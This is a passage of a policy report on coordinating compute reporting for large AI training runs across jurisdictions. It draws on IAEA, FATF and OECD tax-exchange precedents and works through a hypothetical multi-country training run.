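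The IAEA also learned not to rely on visits to declared sites. Avellar and Grunewald note that relying on them contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency now looks at a wide range of information about each state as a whole. Its experience gives a small compute regulator a reason to spend some of its time on customs figures and electricity records, even if it then inspects fewer registered sites.

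### Laws on paper in money-laundering control

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering for more than 200 countries and territories. Regional bodies assess many of the smaller ones, and FATF can put countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list".

This pressure works well on legislation. By 2022, 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and rules by the FATF's standards, up from 36% in 2012. Most did much worse when assessors checked whether the system worked in practice. A small country can copy a model law in a few months, but it still needs investigators. An international review of compute reporting should therefore examine how many forms an authority received, how many it questioned and what it found.

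Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing also reduces the money flowing into a country by 7.6% of GDP on average. Some banks have responded to money-laundering rules by dropping customers in whole countries, because checking each one cost more than the business was worth. Chip sellers and cloud companies could likewise drop customers in countries with weak compute regulators. The American licence rule for Malaysia and four other countries already treats most buyers there as a risk because of where they are.

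In October 2024 the FATF began concentrating its reviews on its own members, high-income countries and countries with more than $10 billion in financial assets. The least developed countries come under the same review only if they pose a significant risk, and they get more time to improve first. The equivalent for compute would be to start with the countries that host sites above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, regardless of income. Malaysia would then be among the first reviewed if its projects are as large as its chip imports suggest, so offers of staff, software and the importer list should come before any threat of a blacklist.

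## Making one report serve several jurisdictions

The US government may soon hold part of the list of chip importers that Malaysia wants. Large training runs create the same problem whenever the developer, the machines and the customers are in different countries. So far, the hypothetical developer has done all its computing in Finland. Suppose instead that it has its headquarters in California, rents the 3,000 GPUs from an American cloud company's data centre in Malaysia, keeps its own 2,000 chips in South Korea, and sells the model in the EU and the United States. The computing still totals 1.07 × 10²⁵ operations.

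### Who must file, and where

Illinois joined California and New York in regulating the largest models when its governor signed SB 315 on 7 July 2026. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers with revenue above $500 million will need a yearly independent audit from 2028. The threshold is again 10²⁶ operations. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that all three state laws cover any developer whose models people in the state can use, wherever the developer is based.

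The table shows what the developer and its suppliers would have to file in 2027, for this run and for a run ten times as large.

| Place | Link to the run | At 1.07 × 10²⁵ operations | At ten times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Customers | Compute notice to the European Commission | The same |
| California | Headquarters, customers | Nothing | Public report on the model; reports of serious incidents |
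| New York, Illinois | Customers | Nothing | Similar to California, plus ownership details from large developers |
| South Korea | 2,000 chips | Nothing about the chips | Nothing about the chips; safety duties if the developer offers the model there |
| Malaysia | 3,000 GPUs | Nothing about the GPUs or the training | The same |
| US government | Home of both companies | Nothing about the training; exporters report some chip shipments | The same |

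For the larger run, the developer would have to describe the same model to three states and send its ownership details to two of them. After a serious incident, it would have 15 days to report to California but only 72 hours to report to New York. If it had signed the EU's code of practice, it would also have between two and 15 days to tell the AI Office, depending on the harm. The simplest way to comply with all these deadlines is to work to the shortest one.

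Only the Commission would receive the number of operations. Nobody would ask which chips the developer used, where they were or who rented them out. The Malaysian and South Korean governments could send inspectors to the machines, but they might never learn that the run had taken place.

### Headquarters, machines or market

A government can attach a reporting duty to the developer's headquarters, to the machines or to the sale of the model.

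A developer's home country, where it has its headquarters, can audit its accounts and question its managers. The 2024 US proposal relied on this power and extended it to companies' foreign branches. But developers have no headquarters-based reporting duty if their home country has no reporting rule, and the United States has had no federal rule since January 2025.

A reporting duty attached to the machines works well for inspections, but it divides the run's compute between countries' reports. Malaysia would see 8.9 × 10²⁴ operations and South Korea 1.8 × 10²⁴, so neither would learn that the model's total exceeded 10²⁵.

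The EU's reporting duty applies to models sold in the EU, and compute from the whole training run counts, wherever it was used. The AI Act also requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative there to keep the technical documentation and answer the AI Office's questions. But the Commission has no power to enter a data centre in Malaysia, for example, and it receives no report on a model that the developer never sells in the EU.

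A market rule for developers works well alongside a location rule for sites and cloud companies, because reports from the sites and cloud companies can be used to check the total that the developer reports. A headquarters rule would still be useful for models that a company trains abroad and keeps for its own use. But if several governments adopt all three rules, one training run could easily require a dozen filings.

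### Accepting another government's report

Governments can reduce the number of reports by accepting ones written for somebody else. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), each of the three American states already lets a developer comply by following a federal standard that the state has designated as substantially equivalent. In Illinois, a state agency consults the attorney general and lists the qualifying federal rules on its website, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A rule qualifies only if it is at least as strict on incident reports, catastrophic risks and independent audits.

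A public list is a good idea for compute reports too, because a developer can look up whether a filing counts instead of arguing about what "equivalent" means. But the existing clauses accept only federal rules. Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly would treat a developer with a similar safety protocol as compliant if the developer agreed to be bound by the EU requirements adopted under Article 56 of the AI Act, the article on codes of practice. Neither the existing clauses nor this bill covers compute figures.

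There is also no federal law on the largest models for Illinois to put on its list. The Great American AI Act, a House draft from June 2026, would suspend state laws on AI development instead of working through these clauses. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* predicts that the laws in California, New York and Illinois would be affected most. Developers would then file one incident report instead of three, but the draft has no equivalent of the ownership filings in New York and Illinois, so ownership information could go unreported.

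The draft's sponsors followed it in July with the FRONTIER Act, which, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, covers developers based on their research and development spending. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of those bills had reached the House floor. Like the bills on chip exports, they will lapse if the current Congress doesn't pass them.

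Recognizing another jurisdiction's compute reports would work better for the jurisdiction with the higher threshold. The EU requires notice from 10²⁵ operations, so California could accept that notice for every model above 10²⁶ that is sold in the EU. The Commission couldn't rely on reports due only from 10²⁶, because they wouldn't cover models between the two thresholds. The jurisdiction with the lower threshold will therefore usually have to collect its own reports, and the others can take copies.

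### Why definitions are easier to agree than a threshold

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes from the United States, Europe and industry. All nine include a safety framework, a risk assessment, measures to reduce the risks and some public disclosure. They differ in which companies, models and harms they cover.

Governments find it hard to agree on a threshold because it determines who bears the costs. In May 2026, CSIS found three models above 10²⁶ operations in Epoch AI's data, all from xAI or OpenAI, and around 15 more between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Those counts look too low, since Epoch AI had listed 33 models above 10²⁵ a year earlier, but they show that a 10²⁵ threshold would cover far more models than a 10²⁶ one. A government whose leading developer trains at 5 × 10²⁵ has an obvious reason to prefer the higher threshold.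 Few companies care nearly as much whether they have to report dense or sparse peak speed, as long as their competitors have to report the same measure.

CSIS is less optimistic about definitions and warns that small differences have often blocked legislation. Many of its examples concern what counts as a catastrophe. Most American bills require at least 50 or 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the EU also includes violations of fundamental rights. These definitions are political choices that a compute form can leave out.

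The form has to cover synthetic data, but governments don't have to settle the dispute over how to count it. If the developer lists each activity on its own line, as Casper and colleagues propose, each authority can add up the lines that count under its own law. Casper and colleagues designed their principles for consistent use across jurisdictions and deliberately took no position on thresholds.

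Governments may not need a treaty to adopt the same form. CSIS attributes much of the existing agreement to the same people and companies taking part in each debate. For example, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported California's SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's code of practice. CSIS also notes that the Global South was not represented. This is a weakness for a compute form because countries such as Malaysia would have to supply the evidence from the machines.

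### One set of figures for several units

An official can use a table of peak speeds and a price per chip-hour to convert the entries on the developer's form into most of the units that laws and bills use. The prices here are $1.80 an hour for the GPUs and an assumed $0.90 for the developer's slower chips.

| Rule or bill | Unit | Calculation | Result for the hypothetical run |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Operations, including private synthetic data | Add every line | 1.07 × 10²⁵, above the threshold of 10²⁵ |
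| California, New York, Illinois, South Korea | Operations; treatment of synthetic data unclear | Add the lines with and without synthetic data | 1.07 × 10²⁵ or 9.2 × 10²⁴, both below 10²⁶ |
| Michigan House Bill 4668 | Cost of computing | Chip-hours × price | About $17 million, above the $5 million test for one model |
| Revoked US order on clusters | Peak speed of each site | Chips × peak speed | 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, both below 10²⁰ |
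| FRONTIER Act | Research and development spending | Not possible from this form | Needs the company's accounts |

The Michigan bill's second test is whether the developer's models cost more than $100 million in computing over the previous 12 months. A form covering one model isn't enough to determine that, but an authority could add up the costs from all of the company's forms. For the FRONTIER Act, a common form would need an extra box for total research and development spending, which includes salaries and other costs unrelated to chips.

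The conversions work because the form contains the inputs. The rounded total in the EU's notice would not be enough.

### What tax authorities exchange

Tax authorities already run a system like this. In 2014 the OECD published the Common Reporting Standard for bank accounts held by non-residents. A bank reports the account to its own country's tax authority, which sends the details once a year to the country where the customer pays tax. More than 100 jurisdictions take part. They agreed on the data fields and file format, but each still sets its own tax rates. Countries could similarly share a format for compute reports and set their own thresholds.

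A cloud company, in the bank's role, would report the developer's GPUs and chip-hours to Malaysia, which would pass the entry to the Commission.

The OECD's country-by-country tax reports are a closer match for the developer's own report. A multinational group with revenue of at least €750 million files one report, normally where its parent company is based, listing its revenue, profit, tax and staff in each country. The parent's government then sends copies to other countries where the group operates. If that government fails to collect or share the report, the other countries can demand it from the group's local companies.

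That last provision matters for the hypothetical run because neither California nor the federal government collects compute figures. The EU would have to keep demanding them from the developer. If the United States later adopted a reporting rule, the Commission could switch to receiving copies without changing the form.

Governments exchange tax data because each expects to collect more tax, whereas Malaysia would gain little by sending chip-hour data to the EU. It might want something in return, such as the names of customers or help with inspections. Utilisation is also much harder to check than a bank balance, so the receiving authority would still need the outside evidence described earlier.

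### Secrets, security and conflicting orders

Exchanging information between regulators would help the Commission get cloud bills from the three quarters of data centres that are outside Europe. Heim and co-authors note that outsiders can verify computing use without seeing proprietary information, so Malaysia could confirm that the 3,000 GPUs were used and for how many hours.

The developer might still object to a foreign government seeing its whole form, but few governments need all of it. The Commission needs every line to calculate the total, but it needs only the country and type of chip, not the street address. Malaysia needs the address and the Malaysian lines. South Korea needs only the entry for the 2,000 chips.

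Article 78 of the AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if an agreement adequately protects it. Tax authorities enforce a similar condition. After hackers stole the records of millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency in 2019, some countries stopped sending it account data. A compute authority that can't protect its files should likewise expect to receive no reports from other countries, even if it sends them its own.

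Security agencies will withhold more information. According to Morrison Foerster, the Illinois law already bars the state's agency from including in its incident report anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or US national security. A common form should let a government mark a field as withheld. Otherwise, a blank could mean either that a site has no chips or that it is secret.

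The hardest cases arise when one government forbids what another requires. China's Data Security Law, for example, prohibits companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. A developer with chips there could break Chinese law by answering a foreign investigation in full.

Tax authorities have partly solved the problem of conflicting national laws. A 2010 American law required foreign banks to report their American customers directly to the US tax service, which conflicted with privacy and bank secrecy laws in many countries. Most of those countries then signed agreements under which banks report to their own government, which forwards the data. Sending compute records between authorities would avoid the same conflict, provided that both governments want the exchange.

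If they don't, the company is stuck between them. American orders can take effect far beyond the United States. According to CSIS, the US government used export controls on 12 June 2026 to block non-citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) says that two leading American models went offline worldwide for 18 days that month because of the government. A similar order could stop the American cloud company from giving its Malaysian usage records to anyone. A reporting rule should therefore let the developer name the order and the missing fields, then prove its figures another way, such as with its own copy of the bill.

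### International initiatives and American resistance

The OECD also runs the closest thing to an international AI report. In 2023 the G7 countries agreed the Hiroshima code of conduct, a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI, and in February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework for it. Companies answer a common questionnaire about how they manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. Large developers have therefore become used to filling in one form for several governments. But answering is voluntary, the answers are mostly descriptive, and the questionnaire has no section on the amount of computing, so an authority couldn't use it to check whether a developer had crossed a compute threshold.

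A newer proposal, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), asks UN members to explore an international AI safety body that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Finland launched the statement with Norway on 21 September. Its 22 original signatories include the president of the European Commission and the leaders of Germany, Canada, Singapore and Kenya. The United States, China, South Korea and Malaysia are not among them, so the EU is the only jurisdiction in the hypothetical run with a signature. The statement does not mention computing, and the reports it asks governments to share are about serious incidents.

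The American government has rejected global governance of AI. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported in June that the government was promoting partnerships between free-market economies instead. At the UN Security Council on 23 September, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). China does not oppose international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). But Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff (2026) also see Chinese ambitions to build alternative institutions, which could leave developers with two international reporting forms to complete.

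Governments have made more progress on sharing warnings about incidents than on compute reporting. The Center on International Cooperation mentions a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) describes a declaration made in Paris on 9 November, in which governments and companies promised to test the most powerful models and share warnings about serious incidents. Rivals can agree to share warnings more easily because warnings are occasional and help whoever receives them, whereas compute reports regularly show a rival how much a country's companies are building.

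Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will in their methods for checking such reports between states, and expect physical access to data centres to substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. The United States and China lack that will and do not offer each other that access.

A common format needs much less, because no government would have to send another a secret. The EU, South Korea and Singapore could publish the same form now, each with its own threshold, and let developers file identical copies. Other countries could join by accepting the form. Most other major economies adopted the Common Reporting Standard without the United States, but a US absence would matter more for compute reporting because the country has most of the world's AI computing power. For runs in the United States, the other authorities would have to rely on whatever records the developer was willing and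 able to send.
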